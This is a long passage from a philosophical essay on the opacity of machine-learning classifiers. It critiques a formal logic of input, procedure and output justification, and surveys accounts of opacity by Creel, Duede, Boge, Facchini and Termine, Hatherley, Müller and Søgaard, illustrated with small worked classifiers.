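It is not clear what T(a) means when a is the photo of a cat. The target is "dog", and T(a) is true at w′ in the transparent example. If T(a) means that the classifier labels a as a dog, then the example describes a classifier that makes a mistake and an agent who does not object. The paper's explanation suggests instead that T(a) means that the process evaluates a *with respect to* the target. But then no formula records the result of the evaluation, so an agent could have all three justifications without any evidence about whether the classifier answers "dog" or "not a dog".

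The obvious remedy is to write ±T(a), as with the features, and choose the sign to match the classifier's label. If the classifier labels the cat correctly, the statement becomes R(a, F(a), ¬T(a)), meaning that the process takes photo a, with its profile, to the label "not a dog". The definition also has a technical flaw, because R relates a photo to two statements, whereas a relation in first-order logic holds between objects, and the objects in D are data points. Adding profiles and labels to the domain as objects would solve this, and ∀x could still range over data points only.

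With these repairs, the 2023 logic handles disagreement better than its predecessor. The bank employee who spotted the typing error believes that the program turns the application into a refusal, even though she rejects the refusal. The program therefore correctly counts as transparent to her.

The paper explains its output example differently. A user rejects the label "dog", and the paper concludes that the classifier is opaque to her. But the formula represents her as disbelieving that the process leads from this photo to this label, and she has just seen the label on the screen. The formula is better than the paper's explanation of it here.

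### An agent who knows nothing

It is easy not to rule something out if one has never thought about it. Suppose a visitor has never heard of the dog classifier. She considers two worlds possible, w and u, and has no evidence beyond the uninformative set {w, u}. At w, the actual world, the cat photo has its real profile and R holds of both photos. At u, the cat photo has none of the three features and R holds of neither photo. The definitions then apply as follows:

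1. F(a) is true at w, so she has not ruled it out and has a justification for the input.
2. Her only evidence set contains u, where R does not hold of a. She has no evidence about what the process does with a, and so no justification for the procedure.
3. Her only scenario leaves both worlds open, and R holds of a at w. She therefore does not disbelieve the result, and has a justification for the output.

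The definition correctly counts the classifier as opaque to her, but she has a justification for the input and the output of a program she knows nothing about. If the clauses still required knowledge and belief, as they did in 2022, she would fail all three.

The input clause excludes nobody. The signs in F(a) record the photo's actual features, so F(a) is true at w if w is the actual world. Since w is one of the worlds K ranges over, no agent can know that F(a) is false. The paper's example of a missing justification for the input avoids this only because the cat photo lacks P1 at w too, although in the story the cat's head does match. One could reply that w is part of the agent's view of things and need not be accurate, since the paper describes the worlds as epistemic possibilities for the agent. The clause would then exclude people whose whole view of the photo is mistaken, but it would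 still include the visitor.

The output clause adds nothing to the procedure clause, at least in models with finitely many worlds, which include all of the paper's examples. Van Benthem and colleagues proved that in such models an agent who has evidence for a statement never believes its negation. Suppose the set X supports the statement. X belongs to at least one scenario, because an agent can start from X and keep adding compatible sets until no more will fit. The sets in that scenario share at least one world, which lies in X. The statement is true in that world, so the agent cannot believe that the statement is false. Anyone with evidence about R for every data point therefore also satisfies the output clause.

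This explains why the agent in the example of a missing justification for the output also has no evidence for the procedure. R holds of the cat photo in neither world, and no finite model could have separated the two failures. Van Benthem and colleagues describe an infinite model in which the implication fails. It has a world for every natural number and, for each number N, an evidence set containing all worlds from N onwards. Any finite number of these sets have a world in common, but no world belongs to all of them. The agent therefore believes every statement, including contradictions, which makes this a poor model of someone with reasonable doubts about a label.

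So if w is the actual world, a classifier is transparent to an agent exactly when she satisfies the procedure clause. Under these definitions, an agent who has a justification for the procedure automatically satisfies the input and output clauses, even though inputs, procedures and outputs are different things and the authors call these three components "related, but irreducible one to another". The 2022 logic did not have this problem because it reserved each operator for its own kind of statement. Once □ and B both apply to R, the general laws of evidence logic connect them.

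### Two wrong manuals

The small classifier of coloured boxes and cylinders shows how little the procedure clause requires. Let P1 mean "red", P2 "cylinder" and T "gets the label 1". There are four facts about the process, one for each object:

- R(blue box, ¬P1 ∧ ¬P2, T)
- R(blue cylinder, ¬P1 ∧ P2, ¬T)
- R(red box, P1 ∧ ¬P2, ¬T)
- R(red cylinder, P1 ∧ P2, T)

Red cylinders have both features and blue boxes have neither, another reason to apply "mutually exclusive and exhaustive" to profiles and not to features.

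Suppose an engineer finds two manuals for this classifier. According to Manual A, the classifier labels cylinders 1 and boxes 0. Manual B reverses these labels.

| Object | Actual label | Label in manual A | Label in manual B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red box | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cylinder | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each manual provides an evidence set containing only the world in which that manual is correct. Manual A happens to be right about the red objects and manual B about the blue ones. For every object, the engineer therefore has a piece of evidence for the correct label, which is all that ∀x□R requires. She satisfies the input clause because she can see the colours and shapes, and the output clause follows from the procedure clause, so the classifier is transparent to her.

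This cannot be right, because the manuals disagree about every object, neither describes the classifier, and she cannot tell which one to trust in a given case. Each manual, together with the set of all worlds, forms its own scenario, and in each scenario two of the four facts are false. By the logic's definition of belief, she believes that the correct account of the classifier, taken as a whole, is wrong.

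The problem is the order of ∀x and □. ∀x□R means that each data point has some piece of evidence, which may differ from point to point. For □∀xR, a single piece of evidence must cover all the data points, and the engineer has no such piece. The 2022 logic used one letter, α, for the whole procedure, so □α required evidence for all of it at once. Writing the quantifier outside the operator dropped that requirement. Moving it inside would be a simple repair.

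The stricter output clause of 2022 would also have counted the classifier as opaque to the engineer, because with two conflicting manuals she does not believe any of the labels. Petrolo and colleagues explain the new clause in terms of a world in the intersection of all the scenarios, which is not the condition in their formula. That condition would also make the classifier opaque to her, because her two scenarios have no world in common. But it would be far too strict, since any two incompatible pieces of evidence would make the classifier opaque, even if they conflicted only about tomorrow's weather.

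Putting the quantifier inside still allows false evidence. In the transparent example, all three checks rely on w′, and the example does not specify whether R holds at w. If R holds of nothing at w, every check still succeeds, and the classifier is transparent to someone whose account of it is entirely wrong. The 2022 logic had the same consequence. Writing ±T, with the sign fixed by the classifier's actual labels, removes part of the problem, because an account that gets a label wrong no longer supports the right statement. But an account can get every label right and still be wrong about how the classifier arrives at them.

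### Neither opaque nor transparent

Definition 3.7 contains another slip, which appears only when the input has more than one data point. Transparency requires the input and output clauses to hold for every data point, so a classifier is not transparent if they fail for even one. Under Definition 3.7, however, a classifier is opaque only if something goes wrong for *every* data point.

Suppose the test set consists of the cat photo a and the dog photo b, and the agent is convinced that no cat's head could match a dog's. In both of her worlds, a has none of the three features, b has all of them, and R holds of both photos with their real profiles. She has ruled out the real profile of a, so she lacks a justification for the input, and the classifier is not transparent to her. But she accepts the profile of b, has evidence about what the process does with it and believes the result, so the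 classifier is not opaque to her either. If transparency is the absence of opacity, the outcome is worse, because the classifier is then transparent to an agent who lacks one of the three justifications.

The paper's examples don't show this gap because the agent in them inserts only one photo. Replacing "for every" with "for some" in Definition 3.7 closes the gap, but then a single misjudged photo in a test set of ten thousand would make the classifier opaque. Taking w as the actual world would also close it, but only because the input clause could then never fail.

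### The tree and the network

The four facts about R are the same for the decision tree and the nine-number network, so the definitions give the same result for both.

An agent does not even need to know which of the two she has. If she tries all four objects and writes down the labels, she acquires an evidence set that contains only worlds in which those four facts hold. This one piece of evidence covers the whole function, so she satisfies even the repaired procedure clause. The classifier is therefore transparent to her, although she knows only which label it gives each object and not how it works. The same would be true of an agent who had read in a mistaken manual that the network was a tree.

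One could use two symbols, say R1 for what the tree does and R2 for what the network does, and stipulate that the agent has evidence for R1 but not for R2. Petrolo and colleagues allow for this, noting that R need not be the only process that turns the input into the output. But nothing in a model would make R2 represent a network, because the hidden units h1 and h2 and the weights have no symbols. Whoever built the model would have to decide beforehand whether the agent understood the network, and the formula would only restate that decision.

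A harder problem is that the logic cannot represent someone who has all nine numbers but has not noticed the rule "both or neither". If her evidence set contains only worlds in which the network has these nine numbers, then "both or neither" is true in all of them, so she also has evidence for the rule. Van Benthem and Pacuit acknowledge that their models retain some of this "logical omniscience", the assumption that agents see every consequence of what they accept. They suggest adding a logic of awareness or of inference where the steps of reasoning matter.

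The logic treats every step of a calculation as already taken. A network with a billion weights would therefore be transparent to anyone whose evidence fixed the weights, since the weights determine every label, even if no human could ever carry out the calculations. This leaves out the obstacle that concerned Humphreys, which is that people may be unable to carry out the steps. The logic can represent people who lack information about a classifier, but not people who have the information and cannot work out what follows from it.

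### Features without names

Heads, noses and whiskers are features that people already have words for. Such features suit an older kind of machine learning, in which researchers first chose which properties of the data the program should use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that modern deep networks don't need researchers to choose these properties, because they form their own representations of the raw data during training. It gives the example of a network trained to classify images of animals and cars, which came to represent fur and car windows in its intermediate layers although nobody had specified those features.

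In a network that classifies photos, P1, …, Pm could stand for the features that the developers supply, which are the brightness and colour of single pixels. A profile would then be a list of perhaps a million values, and would not mention a head. P1, …, Pm could instead stand for the features that the network has learned. People recognise some of these, such as fur and car windows, but *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that machines also have concepts that humans lack, and that even the concepts the two seem to share would turn out to differ on careful inspection.

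A predicate in this logic doesn't need a name, because at each world it is just a set of data points, whether or not anyone can describe the set. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also defines concepts as sets of data points. It studies sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers use to break down another network's internal activity into units, only a few of which are active at a time. The set of inputs that activate a unit counts as a concept, whether or not it matches a human one.

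The small network can be described in the same way. Its hidden unit h1 is above zero for every object except the blue box, and h2 is above zero only for the red cylinder. P1 and P2 stand for these two sets. The blue box has neither feature and gets the label 1, the red cylinder has both and gets 1, and the other two objects share the profile P1 ∧ ¬P2 and get 0. The profile still determines the label, but no combination of the two units picks out the red objects, because the red box and the blue cylinder both activate only h1. The tree and the network now have different profiles, so the logic can distinguish them after all.

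It is much less clear how the definitions apply to an agent who has no concept of a feature. Since she has never considered it, she has not ruled anything out, and by Definition 3.4 she has a justification for the input. Yet in their example of a missing justification for the input, Petrolo and colleagues treat an agent who is unaware that the classifier uses head shape as having ruled out the photo's profile. If nobody has a concept of the feature, the input is justified for everyone according to the formula, but for no one according to their explanation. Neither reading would distinguish the engineer who built the network from a passer-by. A logic of awareness would offer a third possibility, that an agent has no attitude to statements containing terms she does not grasp.

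*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* recommends coining new words for such concepts. A word alone is easy to supply, since "h1" is already a name. We can also describe h1, because it responds to whatever is red or cylindrical or both. For a unit in a large network, the best available description will often fit only roughly. Zhang and colleagues measure the misfit as the share of data points that belong to either the unit's set or the human concept but not to both. They also prove that some misfits are unavoidable. Combinations of units of the most common kind can mark out only convex regions, which contain every point between any two of their points. If something that is not a dog lies between two dogs in the space of the network's internal activity, no such combination matches "dog" exactly.

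A rough match causes trouble for the procedure clause, which requires evidence about every data point. Suppose an engineer calls a unit "dog-like nose", but the unit also responds to some door handles. Her evidence is about a process that uses only noses, while the classifier also uses door handles. The two processes have the same profile for most photos, but for a photo of a door she will get the profile wrong, and perhaps the label.

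A learned feature would still differ from a familiar one even if we had a perfectly accurate word for it. An employee can see whether an object is red without consulting the classifier, so she can check the profile the classifier starts from. But if she can only find out whether a photo has a learned feature by running the network and looking at the unit, her grounds for the profile come from the same computation she is trying to justify.

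## Which part of a machine-learning system is opaque?

The employee who has to run the network to find out whether a photo has a learned feature still has access to the whole program. She can read every weight and look up the value of any unit. If the network is still opaque to her, what is she missing? Several philosophers have tried to answer this by dividing the system into parts, though they divide it in different ways.

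### Algorithm, code and run

Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. Creel sets aside opacity that arises because companies keep their code secret or users lack the training to read it, because she is interested in the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access.

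The bank's loan program illustrates all three kinds of transparency. An employee who knows that the program compares the loan with three times the yearly income has functional transparency. A programmer who has read the code and knows where and how it makes the comparison also has structural transparency. Both may still be unable to explain why the program refused a wealthy applicant on Tuesday. To explain that, someone has to find out that a clerk typed the applicant's monthly income into the field for yearly income.

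Creel's own examples come from science. Climate modellers join separate models of oceans, clouds and ice, then add patches that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. The patches may change which algorithm the program carries out, so a simplified description of the model can be wrong. Creel's example of structural opacity comes from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same function with two standard software packages and discovered unnoticed coding errors. They had known what the packages were supposed to compute, but not how the code computed it. For run opacity, Creel describes telescopes carried by balloons. Cosmic rays corrupt their data by flipping single bits in the electronics.

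A flipped bit could also damage the nine-number network for boxes and cylinders. In the most common 32-bit format, a computer stores the number 2 as a single 1 and 31 zeros. If a cosmic ray flips that 1, the 2 in the formula y = 1 − h1 + 2·h2 becomes 0. The output stays the same for the three objects with h2 = 0, but for the red cylinder it changes from 1 to 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The fault is in neither the rule nor the code, so an engineer could not find it by studying them.

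Creel argues that a person can have any of the three forms without the others. The cosmologists knew the algorithm but not the code, and the engineer with the flipped bit knows both but not the run. It is harder to see how someone could know the code without knowing the algorithm. Creel reads Humphreys as thinking that knowing the code would bring knowledge of the algorithm. In *Extending Ourselves* he called a model transparent if a person can break the process into modular steps, each acceptable both alone and in combination with the rest. Creel objects that people can nearly always do this. Programmers write most code as functions that each perform one task, and anyone can follow the execution from one function to the next, but with a long program they may learn very little about the whole this way.

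### If the computation ran slowly enough

Humphreys supported his view with a thought experiment in which someone slows a computation down until a human could, in principle, examine each step. He claimed that even a computation with no shortcut to its result would then become transparent. Creel gives two replies.

One reply, mentioned earlier, is that the examination may take longer than a human life. A network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications to classify one photo. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 317 years. Humphreys could hardly object to this reply, because in his later article he refused to rely on what is possible only in principle. Under Schliesser's definition, which includes a deadline, the network would count as opaque well before 100 years had passed.

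Creel's other reply also applies to short programs. Following one input to its output shows what the program did with that input, but this is not knowledge of the program. She makes the same objection to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's definition of a "simulatable" model, which is one where a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Some inputs lead almost immediately to an error message, and nobody would call a program transparent because they had followed it that far. Following every path would be better, but a program usually has infinitely many possible inputs, and a person can't be sure of having covered all the paths without already knowing what the program's parts are and how they interact.

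This reply fits ordinary software better than it fits neural networks. Ordinary programs branch, so different inputs run different lines of code. A simple network puts every input through the same multiplications and additions, so no input takes an easier path than another. But a person who follows a single input doesn't learn how it compares with the others. In the nine-number network, the red box and the blue cylinder give exactly the same values for h1, h2 and y. Someone who has worked through only one of them cannot know this, and someone who has worked through both may still not have realised that h1 counts properties.

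Humphreys was therefore partly right. A person who has checked every multiplication is justified in believing that this photo and these weights produce this label, but they have not learned what rule the network uses to classify photos, if there is one they could state.

### Following a network without understanding it

Creel similarly concludes that we lack functional transparency for neural networks, because we know how the learning algorithm works but not how the learned one produces its classifications. With the weights and a new image, one could trace the responses of thousands of artificial neurons and predict the label. She allows that people can in this sense know how the code realises the algorithm, at least in smaller networks. They would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network classifies differently.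 A map of the parts helps explain ordinary software, but it would not help here because the parts are tiny, simple and extremely numerous.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies Creel's scheme more harshly, using "algorithmic" for what she calls "functional". He grants that a trained network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone can inspect the weights and a computer can calculate with them. But he thinks it lacks both functional and structural transparency. The network's algorithm develops by itself during training, so nobody can say which algorithm it is, and this leaves it unclear how the weights realise it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, which Duede wrote with the philosopher Kevin Davey, presents the lack of structural transparency as a consequence of the lack of functional transparency.

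If Duede is right, nobody can have structural transparency without functional transparency, so Creel's three forms are not independent. Her own definition and her second reply to Humphreys both seem to support him. Knowing how the code realises an algorithm appears to require knowing the algorithm. In the reply, she insists that tracing the steps is not enough for structural transparency, yet she credits the reader of a small network only with tracing them. She could keep the three forms independent by accepting tracing as enough, but then Humphreys's slowed-down computation would be structurally transparent too.

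The dispute makes little difference for large networks, since Creel and Duede both consider them opaque. But it matters for someone who can do the arithmetic of the nine-number network and has not noticed the rule "both or neither". On Creel's account, this person probably has structural transparency without functional transparency, while on Duede's they have neither.

### The training and its result

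Duede and Davey consider only the trained network opaque. They use Creel's terms to call the training both functionally and structurally transparent. Students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it themselves.

To show what the trained network lacks, Duede and Davey compare it with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in their 1977 proof of the four colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. The program had to check 1,834 cases and ran for more than a month. No one could check all its steps, but Appel and Haken knew at every point what kind of step it was taking, because it did what they would have done themselves. A network trained on examples could go through the same cases and approve them all. We might be able to tell which case it was working on, but not how it was evaluating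 that case.

The philosopher Florian Boge seems to disagree about the training. He calls a network *h-opaque* ("h" for "how") if people do not understand how it changes its function in response to data, and *w-opaque* ("w" for "what") if they do not understand what it has learned from the data. On his view, deep networks are both, so something about their training must be opaque. Greif uses *h-opacity* more broadly, for any lack of insight into how a model operates.

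Applying Creel's distinctions to the learning algorithm can settle most of this disagreement. Duede and Davey are right that people know this algorithm and understand the code that realises it. But nobody can follow a particular training run in which ten million cases gradually shift a billion weights. Hatherley (2025) mentions in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. A student who has programmed the learning algorithm correctly cannot predict what difference the order will make. Boge's h-opacity is, at least in large part, the run opacity of training.

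### What the network has learned

Boge's other form, w-opacity, concerns what in the data allows a network to succeed. Researchers can investigate this without examining the training or interpreting the network's weights. In 2018 the physicist Spencer Chang and colleagues had networks search simulated data for traces of a hypothetical particle. To find out which physical quantities the networks relied on, they removed the information about one quantity at a time and measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, removing the information about its mass was enough to make the network useless. For another version, the network kept some of its ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly apart.

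The method worked because the physicists knew which quantities to try. Often nobody knows this, and Humphreys had such cases in mind when he returned to opacity in 2021. According to Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys attributed *representational opacity* to deep networks because their representations are implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if people have to infer what it stands for, and with deep networks they often do not know how. It is distributed if many units together represent one feature and each unit helps to represent many features. Most scientific models work differently. In the equation for a weight on a spring, for example, one symbol stands for the mass and another for the spring's stiffness.

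Ratti connects this opacity with a change in who constructs the features. In older work on brain scans, a psychiatrist would help the developers choose features such as cortical thickness, and could explain the choice in psychiatric terms. The high-level features that a convolutional network constructs, called *embeddings*, may have no clear meaning for a psychiatrist, who then cannot check whether they reflect anything that matters in psychiatry. Sometimes learned features have no medical relevance; a network may learn to recognise cancer in medical images from non-medical information accidentally left in them, and score very well until it is given images without that information.

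In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) uses Creel's forms of transparency to argue that without structural transparency we cannot directly see how the hidden units relate to things in the world, and without functional transparency we cannot see whether they relate to them at all. He concludes that we have no good reason to assume that individual units or layers stand for particular aspects of the world. If he is right, talk of representational opacity may sometimes be misleading, because it suggests that a unit has a meaning people have failed to discover, when it may have none. This cannot be true of every network, since the one that learned to tell animals from cars did come to represent fur and car windows.

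Humphreys feared that such systems would push scientists out of the centre of science, but Ratti thinks he exaggerated. People still define the problem, collect the data, decide what makes a data set representative, and choose how to measure success. Whether the opacity matters also depends on what scientists want. Biologists who study cancer cannot turn a large learned model into an account of how tumours develop, but if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. This point about scientists' aims is stronger than the one about human control. Control over the data and the tests is valuable, but it does not reveal which features the network has constructed, which is what people needed to know in the example of the cancer images.

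### Relevant to whom?

Ratti's biologists find the same model opaque for one purpose and satisfactory for another. Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, base their account on cases like this. They criticise Creel for considering only a system's internal workings, which computer scientists tend to care about. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree as opaque as a neural network, because neither reveals the mechanism. Researchers who study human vision regard neural networks as more transparent than systems of explicit rules, because the networks show how something built like a brain could perform the task.

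They distinguish three main forms of opacity:

- **Access opacity.** People have limited access to the parts of a system that they would need in order to explain, predict or control its behaviour. It can affect the training sample, the "training engine" (the procedures by which the system learns) or the learned model.
- **Link opacity.** The system gives scientists too little information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the phenomenon that they are using it to model.
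- **Semantic opacity.** People cannot attach a suitable meaning to the information that the system has learned, or to the inferences it makes with that information.

Access opacity includes the secrecy and lack of technical training that Creel sets aside. A training sample may be opaque because a company refuses to publish it, or because it is too large to check. Some systems learn from the open web, and it is practically impossible to determine afterwards which data influenced them. Developers may also have converted the data into a numerical format that nobody can interpret or convert back. For the training engine and the learned model, Facchini and Termine replace Creel's three forms with five levels of description, from a general specification of what the system does down to its physical execution. The system is opaque to anyone who lacks access to the levels that suit their knowledge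 and purposes.

Facchini and Termine maintain that none of the three main forms of opacity is necessary or sufficient for another. The bank's rule has only link opacity, since everyone can read and understand it but it does not explain why people who borrow more than three times their income fail to repay. The claim that semantic opacity is not sufficient for link opacity is doubtful, because they also write that semantic opacity causes link opacity whenever it affects the levels people need to understand the phenomenon. In those cases it does seem to be sufficient.

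Zednik goes further and makes the relevant elements depend on a person's role. He borrows a list of six roles from the computer scientist Richard Tomsett and colleagues. In the loan system, these are the engineers who create it, the tellers who operate it, the staff who use it to make decisions, the applicants, the earlier customers whose data trained it, and the examiners who check that it obeys the law. Zednik assigns these roles different questions about what the system does, why, how, and where in the hardware. He bases the questions on the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, from whom Creel also took the idea for her three forms.

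Deep networks often learn high-level representations that do not correspond to individual weights, and Zednik thinks even an engineer could explain more by knowing these representations than by knowing every weight. He accepts explanations in terms of magnetised hardware, binary strings or goals as equally legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone. So he would not expect a single answer to the question of which part is opaque.

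Defining opacity relative to a person's role is a sensible guide for people who design explanations, but it works less well as a definition. If relevance depends on the role, whoever defines the roles can influence whether a system counts as opaque. A bank might decide that an applicant's role is only to supply data and receive a decision, and then claim that the system is transparent to applicants because they know all they need for that role. Zednik can appeal to the rights that European data protection law gives applicants, but an applicant in a country without such a law would not seem any better informed than one in Europe.

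Greif asks the more basic question of whether opacity belongs to algorithms or to models. An algorithm is a series of steps, while a model represents some part of the world, and one can understand the first without the second. Greif bases this on Alan Turing's observation that a digital computer can imitate any other machine if it has the right instructions. Because a computer uses the same few operations for everything, those operations do not resemble what they are used to model. Each strut in a scale model of a bridge stands for a strut in the bridge, but the nine numbers of the small network could just as well describe a staircase lamp with two switches, which is on when both are in the same position. Nobody could tell from the numbers whether they were meant for lamps or for boxes and cylinders.

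According to Greif, even small computer models are therefore opaque, and understanding every step of the algorithm would not change this, because people still have to interpret the output to connect it with the world. In *Analogue Models and Universal Machines. Paradigms of Epistemic Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Greif compares deep networks with another approach to AI and concludes that their transparency depends mainly on the purposes of the modelling, rather than on their computational properties. The need for interpretation is a smaller problem for classifiers than it sounds, because the developers usually know what the inputs and outputs mean, for example that x1 is colour and that the label 1 covers red cylinders and blue boxes. They do not know what the quantities computed in between mean, and Greif's argument and Humphreys's representational opacity both apply to those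 quantities.

### A model that changes

Opacity can also arise when a system changes. Developers often retrain classifiers because a model becomes less accurate when new cases stop resembling its training data. *Update opacity* occurs when experts cannot say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same data for two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. A doctor who moves between two hospitals may also get different diagnoses from the same data if each hospital updates its own copy of the system.

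People who work with a classifier gradually learn when to rely on it, but an update can make this experience worthless. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that updates can sharply reduce the joint performance of people and the system until users adjust. One way to limit the damage is to choose updates with a high *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the new one in 95, but the new version gets only 86 of the old version's 90 right. The score is 86/90, or about 0.96. The new version is better overall, but it is wrong in four cases where users had good reason to trust the system. Hatherley argues that the usual explanations of individual outputs do not help here, because they describe only the current version.

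Hatherley classifies update opacity as a subtype of inference-opacity, Anders Søgaard's term for experts' inability to say why a model generally gives the outputs it does. But a user can be unable to explain why an output changed after an update even when the model is perfectly clear. Suppose the bank lowers its loan limit from three times yearly income to two and a half times. An applicant who earns 50,000 and asks for 140,000 would have got the loan last month but not now. An employee who started this week understands the current rule completely, but she cannot explain the change if the bank kept no record of the old rule.

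*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley 2026) deals with this case better. It treats update opacity as a form of access opacity that arises over time, and extends it to changes outside the model, such as a new threshold or a new way of processing the data. A change may be opaque to users because nobody recorded it, because they can't access the record, or because they can't make use of the record, like a clinician who has no time to read documentation during an emergency. Since announcing every change would overload users, the paper proposes notification thresholds, so that they hear about a change only when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system.

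Update opacity concerns what a system used to do, while *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) is about what it might do. Opacity is shallow when the people whose data a system analyses do not know what it does, and standard black-box opacity when the analysts do not know either. Under *deep opacity*, the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do. Müller applies this to privacy, arguing that people cannot give informed consent to an analysis if nobody can say what it might reveal. Shallow and black-box opacity differ in who lacks the knowledge, not in which part of the system is opaque. Deep opacity resembles Humphreys's essential opacity but covers more, because an analyst who had checked every step of a past run might still not know what the system would do with new data.

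### Input, procedure or output

Under the IPO definition, all the kinds of opacity above must fit into these three places. The table applies the definition to a trained classifier, except in the entries that mention the learning algorithm.

| Kind of opacity | What the person does not know | Place in the IPO definition |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (Creel) | Which algorithm the model carries out | Procedure |
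| Structural (Creel) | How the code realises the algorithm | Procedure |
| Run (Creel) | What happened on a particular occasion | Input, if the data were faulty; output, if a hardware fault led to a result that the person doubts |
| H-opacity (Boge) | How training changed the model | Procedure of the learning algorithm |
| W-opacity (Boge) | What the model has learned from the data | Procedure |
| Representational (Humphreys) | What the internal quantities stand for | Procedure |
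| Access to the training sample (Facchini and Termine) | Which data the model learned from | Input in the 2022 version, procedure in the 2023 version |
| Access to the training engine (Facchini and Termine) | How the system learns | Procedure of the learning algorithm |
| Access to the learned model (Facchini and Termine) | How the model works | Procedure |
| Semantic (Facchini and Termine) | What the learned information and the inferences mean | Procedure |
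| Link (Facchini and Termine) | Why the modelled phenomenon occurs | None |
| Update (Hatherley) | Why two versions give different outputs | None |
| Deep (Müller) | What the system might do | Procedure, as long as the system does not change |

Most of the entries fall under procedure, so that category covers very different kinds of ignorance. One person may be unable to read code, while another knows every weight but not what the units represent. The first lacks a justification for the procedure, and the second may lack one too. Output appears in only one entry and covers only faults that somebody notices. If the flipped bit had produced a plausible label, the engineer would have accepted it, and the network would have counted as transparent to her.

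The definition does not cover link opacity because link opacity concerns the world outside the program. A biologist may know what data went into a decision tree, understand how it works and rightly believe its prediction, but still not know what causes the disease. The definition does not cover update opacity either, because it applies to one algorithm at a time. The bank's new employee has a justification for the input, the procedure and the output of the current rule, but cannot explain how it differs from another rule. The time t in the definition does not help her, because it specifies when she has her justifications and not which version of the program they are about.

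## Which properties of a learned model make it hard to follow?

Most kinds of opacity in a trained classifier concern its procedure, but this does not explain why the procedure is hard to follow. People have blamed the number of parameters, the continuous values, the nonlinear functions, the hidden units without a defined meaning, and the way a network learns gradually from its data. It matters which explanation is right, because rounding every weight to 0 or 1, for example, will not make a classifier more transparent if continuous values were never the problem.

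Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines all five candidates with the help of two definitions:

- A network is *inference-opaque* if human experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it predicts an output y as a result of an input x.
- A network is *training-opaque* if human experts cannot say, on inspection, how in general its parameters arose from its training data.

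A doctor can likewise justify a cancer diagnosis either by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms who had cancer. Both definitions refer to experts, so a network is not opaque merely because most of its users know no mathematics.

### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard starts with a model that experts can follow, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, he counts the property as sufficient for opacity. One of his reviewers pointed out that this is John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Søgaard rejects the reverse method, removing a property from a network and checking whether the network becomes transparent, because opacity may have several sources. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

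Søgaard's two transparent models are the decision tree for coloured boxes and cylinders and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which records how common each feature is under each label and treats the features as independent. Both labels are equally likely beforehand. Of the objects with label 1, 90% are boxes and 10% are cylinders, while objects with label 0 are half boxes and half cylinders. (The article gives a different figure for cylinders with label 0, evidently a misprint, since the shares must add up to 1.) For a box, the classifier compares 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and assigns label 1. For a cylinder, it compares 0.05 with 0.25 and assigns label 0. An expert can see why it gives these labels and can recompute the percentages by counting the training cases.

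### Size

Søgaard argues that large networks are inference-opaque because nobody can get to know millions of parameters or hold them in short-term memory. It can even be hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function, since ten hidden units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the output.

To apply his test, Søgaard enlarges the Naive Bayes classifier to a million parameters. He argues that it does not stay transparent, even though an expert can consider each feature separately. His example is a classifier for film reviews. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and an expert can explain that the four outweigh the two. In a review of 100 words, there might be eight positive words and four negative ones. As the reviews get longer, the explanation soon involves more words than anyone can keep in mind. A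 decision tree with millions of nested conditions is no easier to follow.

Size does not make the classifier training-opaque, however. Its parameter for the word "superb" is the share of positive reviews that contain "superb", no matter how many other words the classifier uses.

The test does not quite show that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, because one opaque large model does not prove that every large model is opaque. One transparent nonlinear model is enough, however, to prove that nonlinearity is not sufficient. Suppose a form has a million boxes, and a classifier accepts the form if more than half are ticked. This classifier has a million weights, all equal to 1, but it is easy to understand. So size is sufficient, at most, when the model has no short summary. Søgaard acknowledges that some large models have one, and he recommends looking for smaller models that give nearly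 the same outputs. He adds that removing 19 of every 20 parameters from a million-parameter network would not be enough, because 50,000 would remain.

### Continuous values, nonlinear steps and hidden units

The small Naive Bayes classifier is transparent in both senses, even though it calculates with probabilities, which are continuous. Søgaard answers the objection that probabilities are unusually easy to understand by noting that a perceptron's weighted sum can also be turned into a probability. He adds that a decision tree with a rule about people above a certain height and older than 15 is clear, although height and age are continuous. He concludes that continuity is not enough to make a model opaque in either sense.

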